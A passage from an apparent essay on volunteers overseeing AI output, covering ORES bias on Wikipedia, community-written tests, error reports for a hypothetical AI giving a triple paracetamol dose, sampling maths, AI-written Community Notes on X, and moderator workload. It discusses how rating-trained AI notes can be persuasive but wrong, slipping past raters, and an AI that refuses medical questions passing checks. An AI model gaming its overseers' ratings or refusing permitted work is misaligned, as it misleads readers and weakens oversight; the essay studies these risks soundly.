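| "Maybe damaging" | No account | 13.5% | 19.2% |
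| "Maybe damaging" | Account | 4.6% | 14.3% |
| "Likely damaging" | No account | 33.5% | 50.2% |
| "Likely damaging" | Account | 15.5% | 44.5% |
| "Maybe damaging" | Account, no user page | 5.6% | 18.1% |
| "Maybe damaging" | Account and user page | 4.0% | 7.4% |

The flags made patrollers treat people with and without accounts more equally. At the "likely damaging" threshold, the gap between them fell from 18 percentage points to less than six, mainly because patrollers caught more bad edits by people with accounts. But at the lowest threshold, the gap between people with and without user pages grew from 1.6 points to 10.7.

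Some of those newcomers may have deserved the extra reverts. TeBlunthuis and colleagues also counted how often a third editor undid a revert, which suggests the revert was unfair. Flags made such reversals slightly less common for people without accounts at the two higher thresholds, and made no detectable difference for people without user pages. Even so, a reverted newcomer is less likely to stay, and the researchers believe many of the edits flagged at the lowest threshold came from people who meant well.

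Testing the model alone would not have predicted this. ORES was more biased against people without accounts than against people without user pages, yet its flags narrowed the gap for people without accounts and widened it for people without user pages. Moderators who use Rules Hub would need to check whose posts are removed as well as how often the model is right. For example, if the model mostly removes formal prose by people learning English, a good overall score would not show it.

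### A test that the community writes

Testing Rules Hub on old posts measures how closely it follows the moderators' past decisions, which may have been wrong. In *Wikibench*, Kuo, Kim and colleagues (2024) warn that such records show how people behaved, not how their community thinks they should have behaved. Editors revert harmless edits for various reasons, so a model can score well by copying their habits. Tests written by outsiders can reflect the outsiders' judgement rather than the community's. Kuo and colleagues cite research that found paid labellers often marked harmless phrases in African American English as toxic.

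Wikibench lets Wikipedia's editors create the test cases for AI. They choose which edits to include, and each editor labels an edit independently, for example as damaging or not. They then discuss the edit and settle on a main label. Wikibench keeps the individual labels, so anyone testing an AI can see which edits the editors disagreed on. The older labelling tool for ORES gave each edit to a single person, who had no way to discuss it with others.

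In a field study on Wikipedia, editors used the system to refine the definitions of the labels and decide what belonged in the test. Kuo and colleagues concluded that the results captured both agreement and disagreement well. The results presumably reflect the views of the participants, who may not be typical, and a discussion can favour whoever is willing to argue longest.

A test is more informative if it records where moderators disagree. Suppose health moderators write 200 test questions and agree on what counts as an acceptable answer to 160 of them. One AI gives the preferred answer to 156 of the agreed questions and 24 of the 40 disputed ones. Another gives it to 140 of the agreed questions and all 40 disputed ones. Both score 90%, but the first made 4 mistakes that every moderator would recognise, while the second made 20.

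Moderators could test Reddit Answers with 200 questions without Reddit's permission, since researchers have already asked it thousands. It would help to keep some questions secret, because if Reddit knew them all, it could correct those answers without fixing similar ones. A bad score would still lead to changes only if Reddit agreed to act on it.

### From a dangerous answer to a corrected model

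Halfaker and Geiger describe a case in which volunteers' reports did lead to a change in the model. When ORES began scoring edits on the Italian Wikipedia, an editor named Rotpunkt set up a page where patrollers could list harmless edits that ORES had marked as damaging. Within hours, they were sorting the mistakes by type. Many involved "ha", which means "has" in Italian, but which ORES treated as laughter, a common sign of vandalism in English. Staff removed "ha" from the list of suspicious words for Italian, kept "hahaha", and released a corrected model that clearly did better.

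It worked because the patrollers had a place to report mistakes and engineers who wanted to hear about them. It also helped that the cause was a single word on a list. A language model has no such list, and a wrong dose could have several causes. The AI may have copied a bad comment, applied a good comment to the wrong product, or left out a comment's warning. Each cause needs a different fix from staff, and a moderator who can see only the answer cannot tell which cause is responsible.

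A useful report would therefore combine the platform's records with what the moderator knows. The table shows how this might work for the paracetamol answer.

| What the report contains | Who supplies it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The question, the full answer, and when and where it appeared | Platform, automatically | 5.6 millilitres, below a parent's post |
| The version of the model and the material it used | Platform, automatically | A comment about ordinary syrup |
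| How many people saw the answer | Platform, automatically | 40 readers |
| What is wrong and what a good answer would say | Moderator | It should ask which product the parent has |
| Evidence for the correction | Moderator | The labels of the syrup and the drops |
| The likely harm and how soon it could happen | Moderator | A triple dose within minutes |

If the platform fills in its half of the report when a moderator presses a button, the moderator should be able to finish the rest in a few minutes. Similar reports should go into one file, as Rotpunkt's did, because the cause is easier to find from ten answers that omit a concentration than from one.

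When an AI answer gives the wrong dose of a medicine, no employee can respond quickly enough to protect a parent who is about to give it to a child. A moderator's report should therefore hide the answer in that community automatically, and if a second moderator agrees, the platform should block further AI answers about doses there. A named employee with the authority to change the answer generator should reply within a day and either extend the block to the whole site or explain why not. Within a week, that employee should say what caused the fault and how staff will fix it. Minor errors, such as naming the wrong director in a film recommendation, can wait a month.

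The exact length of these periods is a matter of judgement, and it matters less than what happens when staff miss a deadline. If blocked answers come back automatically, the company can get them restored by ignoring the report, whereas keeping the block until staff respond gives the company a reason to respond promptly. Moderators may block answers they merely dislike, so staff should be able to lift a block early if they publish their evidence that the answer was right.

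Staff also have to show that a fix works. Asking the original question once proves little, because the AI may answer differently each time. If the fault used to appear in one attempt out of five, an unchanged system would have about a 4% chance of showing no fault in 14 attempts, so 14 clean attempts are fairly good evidence of an improvement. The attempts should come after the change and use the version that readers will see.

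Varying the question would show whether staff had fixed the fault or only that one answer. A feature of ORES that let users change one fact about an edit and ask for a new score could serve as a model. In one example, ORES rated an edit harmless with 93.9% confidence if its author had an account and 91.2% if not. For the paracetamol answer, moderators could change the syrup to drops, give the child's weight in pounds, or ask about ibuprofen. They should also include questions that the AI used to answer well, since an AI that refuses to discuss medicine would pass every other check.

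The moderators who reported the fault should judge these results, preferably with someone who wasn't involved in the report. The questions should then be added to the community's permanent test, which staff should rerun whenever they replace the model. Otherwise, an error that had been fixed could return unnoticed.

### How many answers to check

Reports deal only with errors that somebody has noticed. To estimate how common dangerous answers are, volunteers could check a random sample. If a share *p* of all answers is dangerous, the chance that *n* randomly chosen answers include none is

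(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Volunteers who check a sample of 300 AI answers and find none dangerous can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of answers are dangerous. If the true rate were 1%, a sample of that size would contain no dangerous answers only about 5% of the time. Ruling out a rate of *p* with the same confidence takes about 3/*p* answers with none dangerous, so ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000.

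At five minutes each, checking 300 answers takes 25 hours, which five volunteers could finish in a weekend. Checking 30,000 takes 2,500 hours, or almost a year for fifty volunteers who each give an hour a week. But the smaller sample could still miss a lot of harm. On a site that shows 100,000 answers a day, a dangerous-answer rate just under 1% would mean almost 1,000 dangerous answers daily.

The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise every dangerous answer. If they miss one in five, finding none in a sample of 300 rules out only rates above about 1.25%. The sample must also be random, so volunteers should be able to draw it themselves from a complete log. If staff draw it, nobody outside the company can be sure that they haven't left out dangerous answers.

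Volunteers can save a lot of time if they know which kinds of answers could be dangerous. Suppose 2% of answers mention a dose, and all the dangerous answers are among them. If one in 10,000 answers overall is dangerous, then one in 200 of the answers that mention a dose is dangerous. Volunteers would need to check about 600 of these answers to rule out a rate that high, which would take 50 hours instead of 2,500.

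This shortcut fails if the dangerous answers are outside the search results. The page that recommended kratom was about managing pain without opioids, so a search for doses might have missed it. Volunteers would also have to sample the remaining 98% of answers, and finding no dangerous answers in 300 of those would again rule out only a rate of about 1% or higher.

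## Volunteers rating notes written by AI on X

On X, formerly Twitter, volunteers rate Community Notes written by AI before the public sees them, whereas error reports and random checks come after readers have seen an AI's answer. Community Notes are short corrections, usually with a link to a source, that appear beneath misleading posts. AI has been able to write them since September 2025, but a note becomes public only if enough volunteers with different views rate it helpful.

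### Why a majority does not decide

The programme began in January 2021 as Birdwatch. Under the rules Twitter published in 2022, contributors needed a verified phone number, six months on the site and no recent rule violations. They started by rating other people's notes, and could write their own once they had shown they could reliably tell helpful notes from unhelpful ones. They did not need to know about any particular subject. About 1.4 million people had enrolled by March 2026, according to *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank.

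Raters mark a note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X then uses a "bridging algorithm", which favours notes that people who usually disagree with each other find helpful. It does this because, under a simple majority, the political side with more raters could publish its own notes and block the other side's.

Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, give the formula at its core. Three of them work on Community Notes at X. The algorithm predicts the rating that user *u* will give note *n* as

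*r*ᵤₙ = μ + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ.

A helpful rating counts as 1, somewhat helpful as 0.5 and not helpful as 0. The global average, μ, reflects how generous raters are overall. The rater term, *i*ᵤ, is higher for people who like most notes. The factors *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ describe the viewpoints of the rater and the note, and their product raises the prediction when the viewpoints match and lowers it when they oppose each other. The note term, *i*ₙ, is the approval that the other terms don't explain. X shows the note if this term passes a threshold.

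A computer finds the values that best fit all the ratings. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) reports that the rater's viewpoint factor closely matches the political left-right divide, even though the computer has no data on how anyone votes.

Suppose 80 left-leaning and 20 right-leaning people rate two notes. The left-leaning raters have a viewpoint factor of −1 and the right-leaning raters have a factor of +1. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that every rater term is zero, the global average is 0.2 and the threshold is 0.4.

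| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful ratings from 80 left-leaning raters | 72 | 56 |
| Helpful ratings from 20 right-leaning raters | 2 | 14 |
| Total out of 100 | 74 | 70 |
| Note's viewpoint factor | −0.4 | 0 |
| Note term | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Shown? | No | Yes |

For Note A, the formula predicts 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.9 for left-leaning raters and 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.4 = 0.1 for right-leaning ones, which matches how they voted. Note A got more "helpful" ratings than Note B, but the viewpoint factors explain much of its support. Note B was rated equally well by both sides, so the formula attributes its support to the note term.

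The real algorithm also pulls a note's term towards zero when the note has few ratings. In practice, a note needs about ten ratings before X will show it.

### What the AI may do

Li and colleagues proposed letting AI choose posts, research them and write notes, but having only people rate the notes. They argued that people trust Community Notes because of who evaluates the notes, not who drafts them.

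"Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs" names four risks of notes written by AI. The first is that AI trained to earn helpful ratings might learn to write notes that are persuasive but wrong. The paper suggests having one AI attack a note and another defend it, so that raters have more to judge by than how convincing the note sounds. The other risks are that people might lose interest in writing notes if AI wrote most of them, that notes might become bland and alike, and that there might be too many for raters to handle.

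X opened the system to AI writers a few months later. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules. Anyone with a suitable X account can run an AI writer, but it must first pass automatic checks on 50 trial notes. At least 95% of the notes must have working links, and no more than 2% can be flagged as abusive by a classifier. Another model predicts whether raters will find the notes helpful, but none of these checks establishes whether a note is true.

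After that, ratings determine how many notes an AI may submit. X subtracts the AI's unhelpful notes from its helpful ones and divides the result by its total number of notes, leaving out recent notes that hardly anyone rated. An AI with 14 helpful notes and 4 unhelpful ones out of 100 scores 10% and may submit 50 notes a day. At 20% it may submit 500. If at least eight of its last ten notes that received a verdict were unhelpful, its limit falls to two a day.

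Raters therefore remove individual bad notes and also restrict what the AI can do later. On Wikipedia, editors have to find a faulty bot's operator or ask an administrator to block the bot, whereas X automatically reduces an AI writer's quota in response to ratings. But X's raters cannot question an operator or refuse a bot permission to run, and they work under rules that X wrote.

The volunteers also have power only over notes. When someone asks Grok, X's chatbot, whether a post is true, nobody has to approve its reply. In February 2026, X added Grok to Community Notes through a feature called Collaborative Notes. Grok drafts a note and revises it in response to contributors' ratings and suggestions, according to *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026).

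### X becomes the main writer

AI took over much of the writing within a year. Eight AI accounts wrote 5–10% of each day's visible notes, according to an early count in the Columbia Journalism Review. Mantzarlis (2025) reported in *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes* that by November 2025 the most prolific contributor was a bot called Zesty Walnut Grackle. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of visible notes, according to Indicator, a news site that covers social media.

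Indicator then believed that hobbyists and researchers ran the bots, but it learned in the autumn that X itself ran most of them. In September, six accounts using X's own program, the Community Writer, produced 55% of all notes that raters found helpful and more than 90% of the notes submitted by AI, according to DiResta (2026), in *Briefing*. X publishes every note and rating, labels AI notes for raters and has released the program's code, but people who studied the data closely had not known who ran the most prolific AI accounts.

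Miller and colleagues, who work for X's parent company, say that the Community Writer uses the same public interface and faces the same quotas as other AI writers. But X can run its own models and search its own posts without paying the prices it charges outsiders. In June the Community Writer drafted notes about 240,000 times and submitted about 40,000, of which raters approved roughly 3,600. Few volunteers could afford to run a competing bot on that scale.

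Most of the selection therefore happens before a volunteer sees anything. One model estimates which posts are likely to end up with a helpful note, and drops 83% of the posts in the largest pool. Other models reject weak drafts. Once a note is submitted, another model can delete it after as few as three ratings if it looks likely to fail. These filters save volunteers' time, and people can still write notes on any post that the AI ignores. But X's program increasingly determines which notes reach the raters, who can reject only the notes they see.

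### How raters judge AI notes

The R Street Institute examined 31,464 AI notes from September 2025 to March 2026. Raters approved 18.0% of them for display, compared with 8.9% of human notes. Among notes that got a clear verdict, 88.8% of the AI notes and 68.5% of the human ones were rated helpful.

Li and Bakker found the reverse when they tested their own AI writer. Between November 2025 and January 2026, it wrote 1,614 notes, which they compared with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. X showed 13.1% of the AI notes and 18.0% of the human notes.

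The two results probably differ because they cover different sets of posts. People can write notes on any post, including obscure ones that hardly anyone will rate, while AI writers get only posts that users have questioned, so comparing all AI notes with all human notes favors the AI. On posts that had both kinds of note, people had the advantage because they didn't have to wait for other users to question the post. On these posts, 66% of the human notes came first, and the median human note got 51 ratings, compared with 22 for the median AI note.

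Li and Bakker tried to correct for this by using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes then scored slightly higher, at 0.21 compared with 0.18. In a separate check, 71% of direct comparisons by the same rater were ties, and the AI note won 54.4% of the rest, a real but small advantage.

Raters thought the AI cited better sources and used more neutral language. Their main complaint was that many of its notes were unnecessary, often because it had taken a joke or an opinion literally. The AI's notes were also longer and harder to read.

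Miller and colleagues report that X showed 86% more notes a day in September 2026 than just before AI writers arrived. The effect of AI writers on human writers is less clear. Indicator found that the number of people writing at least one note a month fell by 8.4% in 2025, but AI writers arrived only in the last third of that year. The R Street Institute found that the number of human notes stayed fairly stable until March 2026. In June, 42% of posts with a helpful note had no note proposed by a person. Miller and colleagues infer that people saw no need to write an alternative, but some of those posts may never have attracted a human writer.

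### Whether the notes are accurate

The most encouraging figure on accuracy comes from a 2024 study in the medical journal *JAMA*, which found that 97% of the notes it examined on COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate, as Miller and colleagues report. It came out before X allowed AI to write notes. The three 2026 evaluations mainly measured whether raters liked AI notes, and none had specialists check whether the notes were correct.

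In Li and Bakker's study, raters who found fault with a note could tick "incorrect" as a reason. They did so in 24.0% of cases for AI notes and 22.6% for human notes, a difference that could be due to chance. This suggests that the AI's advantage came from its sources and tone, and that raters did not find it more accurate than people. Raters can also miss errors, so these figures cover only the errors they noticed or thought they had noticed.

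The risk of persuasive but wrong notes has probably grown since Li and colleagues described it. X trained one of its two writing models on what people had found helpful, and filters the drafts by predicted approval. This should make notes more accurate if raters reliably rate inaccurate notes lower, but otherwise it will favour notes with errors that raters cannot see.

### Notes that arrive late or never

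For notes that got a verdict, the median wait was 6.0 hours for AI notes and 6.3 for human ones, according to the R Street Institute. One in ten took nearly two days. These times exclude any delay before the note was submitted. In June 2026, half the posts in the fastest pool open to AI writers were more than three hours old when they entered it. Notes can still reduce harm at that point. Miller and colleagues cite research in which reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared, but a note does not help people who read the post before it appeared.

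Most notes never appear. DiResta reports that 88% of all notes still have the status "Needs More Ratings", a share that has hardly changed in three years. The name is misleading because some of these notes have plenty of ratings but not enough agreement. Of roughly 22,500 AI-written notes without a verdict, the R Street Institute counted only 7,040 as short of ratings. A filter had blocked the others because their support came mainly from one political side.

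The R Street Institute estimates that about 6,200 of those 7,040 notes would succeed if enough people rated them. The estimate assumes that these notes are as good as the ones with verdicts, which is doubtful because people may have ignored many of them as pointless. Finding the extra raters would also be hard, since [volunteer time is limited](#).

A well-supported note can fail even when many people rate it. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) describes a false claim that officials had rigged the vote count in the Los Angeles mayoral election. The Associated Press and California's governor disputed the claim, and both people and AI submitted notes on it, but none of the notes passed.

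Requiring both sides to agree also lets either side block a note. The Columbia Journalism Review describes a note that raters approved within about three hours. The author of the post it corrected then asked more than 160,000 followers on Telegram to rate it unhelpful, and about a day later the note lost its approval. The timing does not prove that the followers caused this. The Tow Center, a journalism research group, found at least twenty similar appeals.

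### A wrong dose that both sides like

Bridging removes some political bias, but it does not correct mistakes that both sides share. Suppose a post correctly says that a 12-kilogram child needs 1.8 millilitres of concentrated paracetamol drops. An AI note wrongly changes this to 5.6 millilitres, the dose for the ordinary syrup, and links to the syrup's label. The note is polite, clear and sourced, so raters on both sides could mistake it for a helpful correction.

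In a hypothetical case, 50 left-leaning and 50 right-leaning people rate the note, including two pharmacists on each side. All four pharmacists reject it, but 72 of the other 96 raters, 36 from each side, find it helpful. The note's viewpoint factor is zero and, with the same global average as before, its own term is 0.52, which is above the threshold of 0.4.

The algorithm has no information showing that four of the 28 people who objected were pharmacists, and it might even give their later ratings less weight. According to Social Media Today, contributors lose "impact" when they rate a note differently from the status it later reaches. This discourages people from rating out of bias, but it also penalises a specialist who spots an error that everyone else misses.

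Li and Bakker found that their AI's advantage over human writers was larger on health and medicine than on most other subjects. They suggest this is because authoritative sources are easy to find, which may well be right, and many medical notes need only a link to good evidence. But the finding is based on ratings, and the paracetamol note would have received good ratings too.

A medical subreddit could use the same formula, because the formula detects whatever divides the raters, which need not be politics. The divide there might be between doctors and patients, in which case the notes that passed would be ones both groups accepted. That would be an improvement. But if pharmacists and doctors rated most notes in much the same way, the pharmacists' ratings would carry no extra weight on notes about doses.

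### What weighting by knowledge would need

Counting a pharmacist's rating more heavily could help, but it is hard to choose a weight because one large enough for an obscure post would be too small for a popular one. In the example, each pharmacist would need more than six times the weight of another rater to keep the note off the site. If 1,000 people had rated it in the same proportions, still with only four pharmacists, each would need more than 62 times the weight.

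X would do better to ask two separate questions about each note. All raters could judge whether the note was clear and needed, while people who knew the subject judged whether it was correct. A note would have to pass both tests.

Suppose four specialists check each medical note. Each catches 80% of dangerous errors and wrongly objects to 5% of good notes, and they make their mistakes independently. If one objection blocks a note, they will stop 99.8% of the dangerous notes but also 18.5% of the good ones. If blocking a note takes two objections, they will stop 97% of the dangerous notes and only 1.4% of the good ones. The results would be worse if the specialists had all learned the same outdated advice.

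X would first have to find these specialists. It could check professional licences without publishing anyone's name, although some contributors would not want to identify themselves to the company. It could also give people [test questions with known answers](#), which would let in a knowledgeable parent or a retired nurse. Past success on Community Notes would be a poor substitute, because it mostly reflects how often someone agreed with the eventual result. The qualification would have to be narrow, since a pharmacist's opinion deserves extra weight on doses but not on election law.

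X would also need a rule for when no specialist is available. Holding back every medical note until four pharmacists had read it would prevent some bad advice but also delay correct warnings about dangerous posts. X could let through notes that only link to official guidance and hold those that give a dose.

The harder problem is that if licensed professionals could block notes, some users would distrust the professionals and see them as no different from the official fact-checkers. DiResta supports Community Notes partly because a correction from ordinary users can persuade people who distrust institutions. Publishing the reason for each objection might help, especially when it is as easy to check as the concentration on a bottle.

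A specialist veto would not help get a correct note about vaccines shown if one political side rejected it. Specialists would need the power to overrule the other raters, and X designed Community Notes so that nobody has that power.

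## Time, motives and pay of volunteer overseers

A rule that four pharmacists must read every medical note works only if four pharmacists have time. Bot trials, random checks and error reports also take hours. Volunteer moderators mostly work in short bursts between other things, and the amount of text an AI produces doesn't depend on how many of them are free.

### How many hours moderators work

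Reddit's moderators together worked at least 466 hours a day in 2020, according to *Measuring the Monetary Value of Online Volunteer Work* (Li, Hecht and Chancellor, 2022). Hiring people to do this work would have cost about $3.4 million a year at $20 an hour, the median rate that US content moderators advertised on the freelance marketplace UpWork. That sum was about 3% of Reddit's revenue in 2019. At the median rate in the Philippines, $6 an hour, the work would have cost about $1 million a year.

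The estimate comes from moderator logs, private records of each removal, approval or ban. Eighty-four subreddits already published theirs. The researchers invited 400 others at random, and 36 agreed to share their logs, which led to six more. Excluding bots, the data covered more than 800,000 actions by over 900 people.

The logs show only when each action ended, so the researchers estimated its length as the time since the same moderator's previous action. If a moderator removed one comment at 9:00:00 and another at 9:00:20, the second removal counted as taking 20 seconds. After a gap of more than a minute, they assumed the moderator had been doing something else and used that person's median time for that kind of action. They then used public activity, such as comments marked as official, to estimate the hours of all 21,522 active moderators.

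Active moderators spend an average of about 78 seconds a day on moderation, but the work is unevenly spread. In the logs, the busiest tenth did 68% of it, at 3 to 40 minutes a day each, while the median moderator spent ten seconds a day.

The true total is certainly higher, because the logs leave out answering messages, discussing hard cases and writing bots. The one-minute limit also undercounts careful work. A pharmacist who spends three minutes checking an answer before removing it might be credited with eight seconds, and one who checks it and leaves it up might be credited with none. The method is therefore least reliable for the careful reading that overseeing AI requires.

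Checking all 400 daily AI answers on the hypothetical medical subreddit would take 20 hours a day. Twenty-three such subreddits would use up nearly all the moderation time that Li, Hecht and Chancellor found on the whole of Reddit. At $20 an hour, which few pharmacists would accept, checking one subreddit's answers would cost $146,000 a year.

### Why people moderate and why they stop

Asikin-Garmager, Liou and colleagues (2026), in *Fueling Volunteer Growth*, surveyed 805 administrators on six language editions of Wikipedia. Most said they were proud of the work, and they cared more about helping others and fighting misinformation than about status or friendship. About 87% had rarely or never considered quitting. These results may be a little too positive, because contented administrators may have been more likely to reply. The researchers, who all work for the Wikimedia Foundation, also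 did not approach former administrators who had left on bad terms.

Nearly all the administrators had experienced conflict, and 69% reported abuse or harassment. Former administrators said they had left because their lives had changed, they had come into conflict with other editors, or administrative work had crowded out the tasks they enjoyed.

Conflict also drives moderators away elsewhere. *Why do volunteer content moderators quit?*, a survey of Facebook and Reddit moderators led by Angela Schöpke-Gonzalez of the University of Michigan, links their distress to struggles with fellow moderators, harmful behaviour by team leaders and lack of time. Software that removes abusive posts would do little to resolve conflicts within a moderation team. *The Moderator Experience*, a report by IFTAS, a group that supports volunteer moderators, found that one in five of the moderators it surveyed reported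 burnout.

AI gives moderators more disputes to handle. Gilbert writes that AskHistorians' moderators used to spend their time evaluating expertise and now have to evaluate "humanity" as well. Each suspected AI post can lead to an accusation, an upset user and an appeal, and dealing with these may be more tiring than reading the post.

On the largest Wikipedias, the main problem is finding new administrators. Of the 21 editions with the most active administrators, 14 had fewer in 2025 than in 2018, and English Wikipedia lost the most. Asikin-Garmager and colleagues found that departures had stayed fairly steady but too few people had replaced those who left. In their survey of 2,244 editors eligible for the role, 66% of those who did not want it preferred to edit, and 55% thought the work would take too much time.

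This decline began years before ChatGPT, so AI did not start it. But people who turn down administrative work because they would rather write articles are unlikely to volunteer to check AI-generated text.

### arXiv runs short of reviewers

arXiv, an online archive where researchers post papers before peer review, relies on volunteer moderators who know a subject. It received 9,869 papers in September 2016 and 20,569 in September 2024, according to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. In September 2026 it received 40,363, which generated almost 9,000 support tickets. Submissions had taken eight years to double and then doubled again in two. Unless moderators now give more hours than in 2024, they have half as long for each paper.

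Much of this may be good work, since arXiv lets researchers use AI if they disclose it. But arXiv also complains of papers with little substance and of authors who split one study into several papers. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its editorial advisory council, said a fairly small group of authors was taking up a disproportionate share of moderators' time, according to Gault (2026). Good papers could wait days or weeks as a result.

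On 1 October arXiv limited each person to submitting two papers a month, with no more than three active at once. Boboris called this a stopgap while arXiv improved its tools and worked out new rules. Moderators had previously restricted unusually prolific authors case by case, which was manageable when writing a paper took months.

Submissions then rose to a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The cap may still have slowed growth. October has an extra day, so daily submissions rose by only about 1%, whereas monthly submissions had grown by almost 3% a month on average over the previous two years. But one month is too short to tell, especially as submissions vary with the academic year.

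The cap applies only to the person who submits the paper, so members of a large collaboration can get around it by taking turns, as the astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) pointed out. It also cannot reduce total submissions much if the growth comes from thousands of people who each submit one paper.

Avasthi (2026) objects that the cap makes the pace of science depend on how much free time volunteers have. A researcher with automated experiments could well have three good results in a month. The objection is fair, but lifting the cap would not add moderators. The queue would grow, and other people's first papers would wait behind that researcher's third.

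The arithmetic is the same for an answer generator. If volunteers give *H* hours a day, each check takes *m* minutes and the AI writes *N* answers, they can check a share of

60*H* / (*mN*).

If volunteers have 10 hours and each answer takes three minutes to check, they can check half of the AI's answers when it writes 400, but only 5% when it writes 4,000. Random sampling helps them estimate the error rate, but most answers still reach readers unchecked. A platform could instead limit its AI to the number of medical answers that volunteers have time to review. It could enforce this limit more easily than arXiv can, because the AI is the only author and the platform controls it. But the platform would also have less reason than arXiv to set a limit, since more answers can mean more advertising.

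### Whether AI drains the communities

AI has reduced the number of people asking questions on Stack Overflow far more than it has increased moderators' work. The table gives counts from the site's public database, as reported in KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026).

| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014 (peak) | 207,169 |
| November 2022 (ChatGPT's release) | 109,120 |
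| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

Monthly questions on the site had already fallen by 47% from their peak by November 2022, when ChatGPT was released. If they had kept falling at that rate, there would still have been about 82,000 in September 2026, so the earlier decline explains only a small part of the collapse. The real fall is probably even steeper, because the database leaves out deleted questions and older questions have had more time to be deleted.

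AI is very likely the main cause of the rest. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that the share of developers using AI tools in the company's annual survey rose from 44% in 2023 to 79% in 2025. In *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities*, Pang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that AI accelerated the decline but was not its sole cause. They point to large layoffs at the company in October 2023, but these came almost a year after ChatGPT's release. The long decline since 2014 is better evidence for their view. The strike and the dispute over data may also have driven some people away, and people have less reason to ask questions on a site where fewer people answer.

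Visits fell less sharply, at least at first. Pang and colleagues cite research that found a 12% drop in daily visits to Stack Overflow after ChatGPT's release, while more sociable forums on Reddit held up better. In their own survey of 217 people, users still turned to communities for questions that were complicated or where trust mattered. Some respondents came from Reddit and similar sites, so the group probably liked such communities more than most people do.

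The loss of experts may matter more for oversight than the loss of questions. Kenny Ching of the University of Auckland followed 24,304 Stack Overflow contributors for 17 months and found that those with high reputations were withdrawing at an accelerating rate, according to The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026). Some of them may simply have run out of interesting questions to answer.

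Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026) quotes Stack Overflow's senior vice-president of community, who replied that reports of the site's death confuse a change in how people find knowledge with its disappearance. The archive survives and AI systems draw on it, but people cannot use it to check whether a chatbot's advice about software released this month is right.

The site gets about 32 new questions a day, so moderators could easily check an AI answer to each one. But programmers now ask most of their questions in private conversations with AI, where volunteers cannot see the replies. A shrinking site also has fewer people to elect as moderators.

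Wikipedia has lost much less. In October 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation reported that human page views had fallen by about 8% in a year, after correcting for bots that imitate human readers. It thought AI and social media were responsible. Editing shows no similar fall. Wikipedia's language editions together received about five edits a second in the year to September 2025, or roughly 430,000 a day. That is more than the 290,000 Halfaker and Geiger reported in 2019, although the two counts may treat bots differently.

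Asikin-Garmager and colleagues cite research that traced part of Wikipedia's earlier loss of active editors to automated tools and stricter rules, which were meant to stop vandals but also put off newcomers. Fewer readers could also hurt Wikipedia later, because its editors start out as readers.

### What payment does to motives

Paying volunteers might get more hours from them, but it might also weaken their motivation to volunteer. In an experiment published in 2000, the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini had Israeli students collect donations for charity door to door. They gave some students only encouragement, and also promised others 1% or 10% of what they collected, paid from the researchers' funds. The students promised 1% collected the least. Those promised 10% collected more than that, but no more than the unpaid students.

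The students collected for a single day, whereas a moderator might serve for ten years, so the result may not carry over. Nobody seems to have run a similar experiment on moderators. Still, the result suggests that a token payment could be worse than none, because it leads people to compare their effort with the money. Wikipedia's administrators, who mostly talk about pride and usefulness, seem like people this might affect.

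### The AOL community leaders

Payment also raises the question of whether a volunteer is legally an employee. In the 1990s America Online (AOL), then a leading internet provider, relied on thousands of volunteers called community leaders to host chat rooms and enforce its rules. They received free or discounted accounts. AOL trained them, assigned them shifts and required them to file reports.

In 1999 former community leaders brought a class action against AOL, arguing that it owed them the minimum wage as employees. AOL closed the programme in 2005 and later settled for $15 million, so no court made a final ruling on their claim. Li, Hecht and Chancellor cite the suit as an example of how volunteers suffer when they don't know what their work is worth.

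US wage law makes it much harder to volunteer for a business than for a charity, and a company cannot make someone a volunteer just by calling them one. Courts consider whether the person expected anything in return and how much control the company had. Reddit's moderators choose their own hours and receive no wages, which supports treating them as volunteers. Reddit's threats to replace inactive moderators may weaken that case because they suggest company control.

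A platform that makes its unpaid overseers of AI more dependable also makes them look more like staff. If someone has to respond within minutes when an AI gives a wrong dose, the platform needs a rota, training and a way to check that people turn up. AOL faced legal trouble over its volunteers under much the same conditions.

### Six ways to support the work

Paying for each check would be the most direct way to get reviewers when a platform needs them. At $20 an hour, a three-minute check costs $1, so checking 400 answers a day on a subreddit would cost $400 a day. But a fee per check rewards haste, and a reviewer could ask a chatbot for a verdict and still be paid. Stack Exchange had this problem even with reputation points, which have no monetary value. Small, frequent fees also look like wages, and Gneezy and Rustichini's result suggests they could discourage existing volunteers, so such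 fees would suit hired reviewers better than volunteer moderators.

Moderators could also receive a share of the income from selling a community's data. In the prospectus for its 2024 public offering, Reddit disclosed data-licensing contracts worth $203 million in total, running for two to three years. It expected at least $66.4 million of this in 2024. Five per cent of that minimum is $3.3 million, about what Li, Hecht and Chancellor estimated it would cost to replace the moderators' logged work in 2020.

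The argument for sharing data revenue with moderators is that they make the data worth buying by removing spam and abuse, but the people who wrote the posts have at least as good a claim. Divided equally among the 21,522 active moderators, $3.3 million would give each about $154 a year. That is less than a pharmacist earns in a full day, but perhaps enough to make moderating feel like a badly paid job. The payments would also support the argument that moderators are employees. And moderators who earned more when AI companies bought more data would have a reason to be lenient when overseeing AI.

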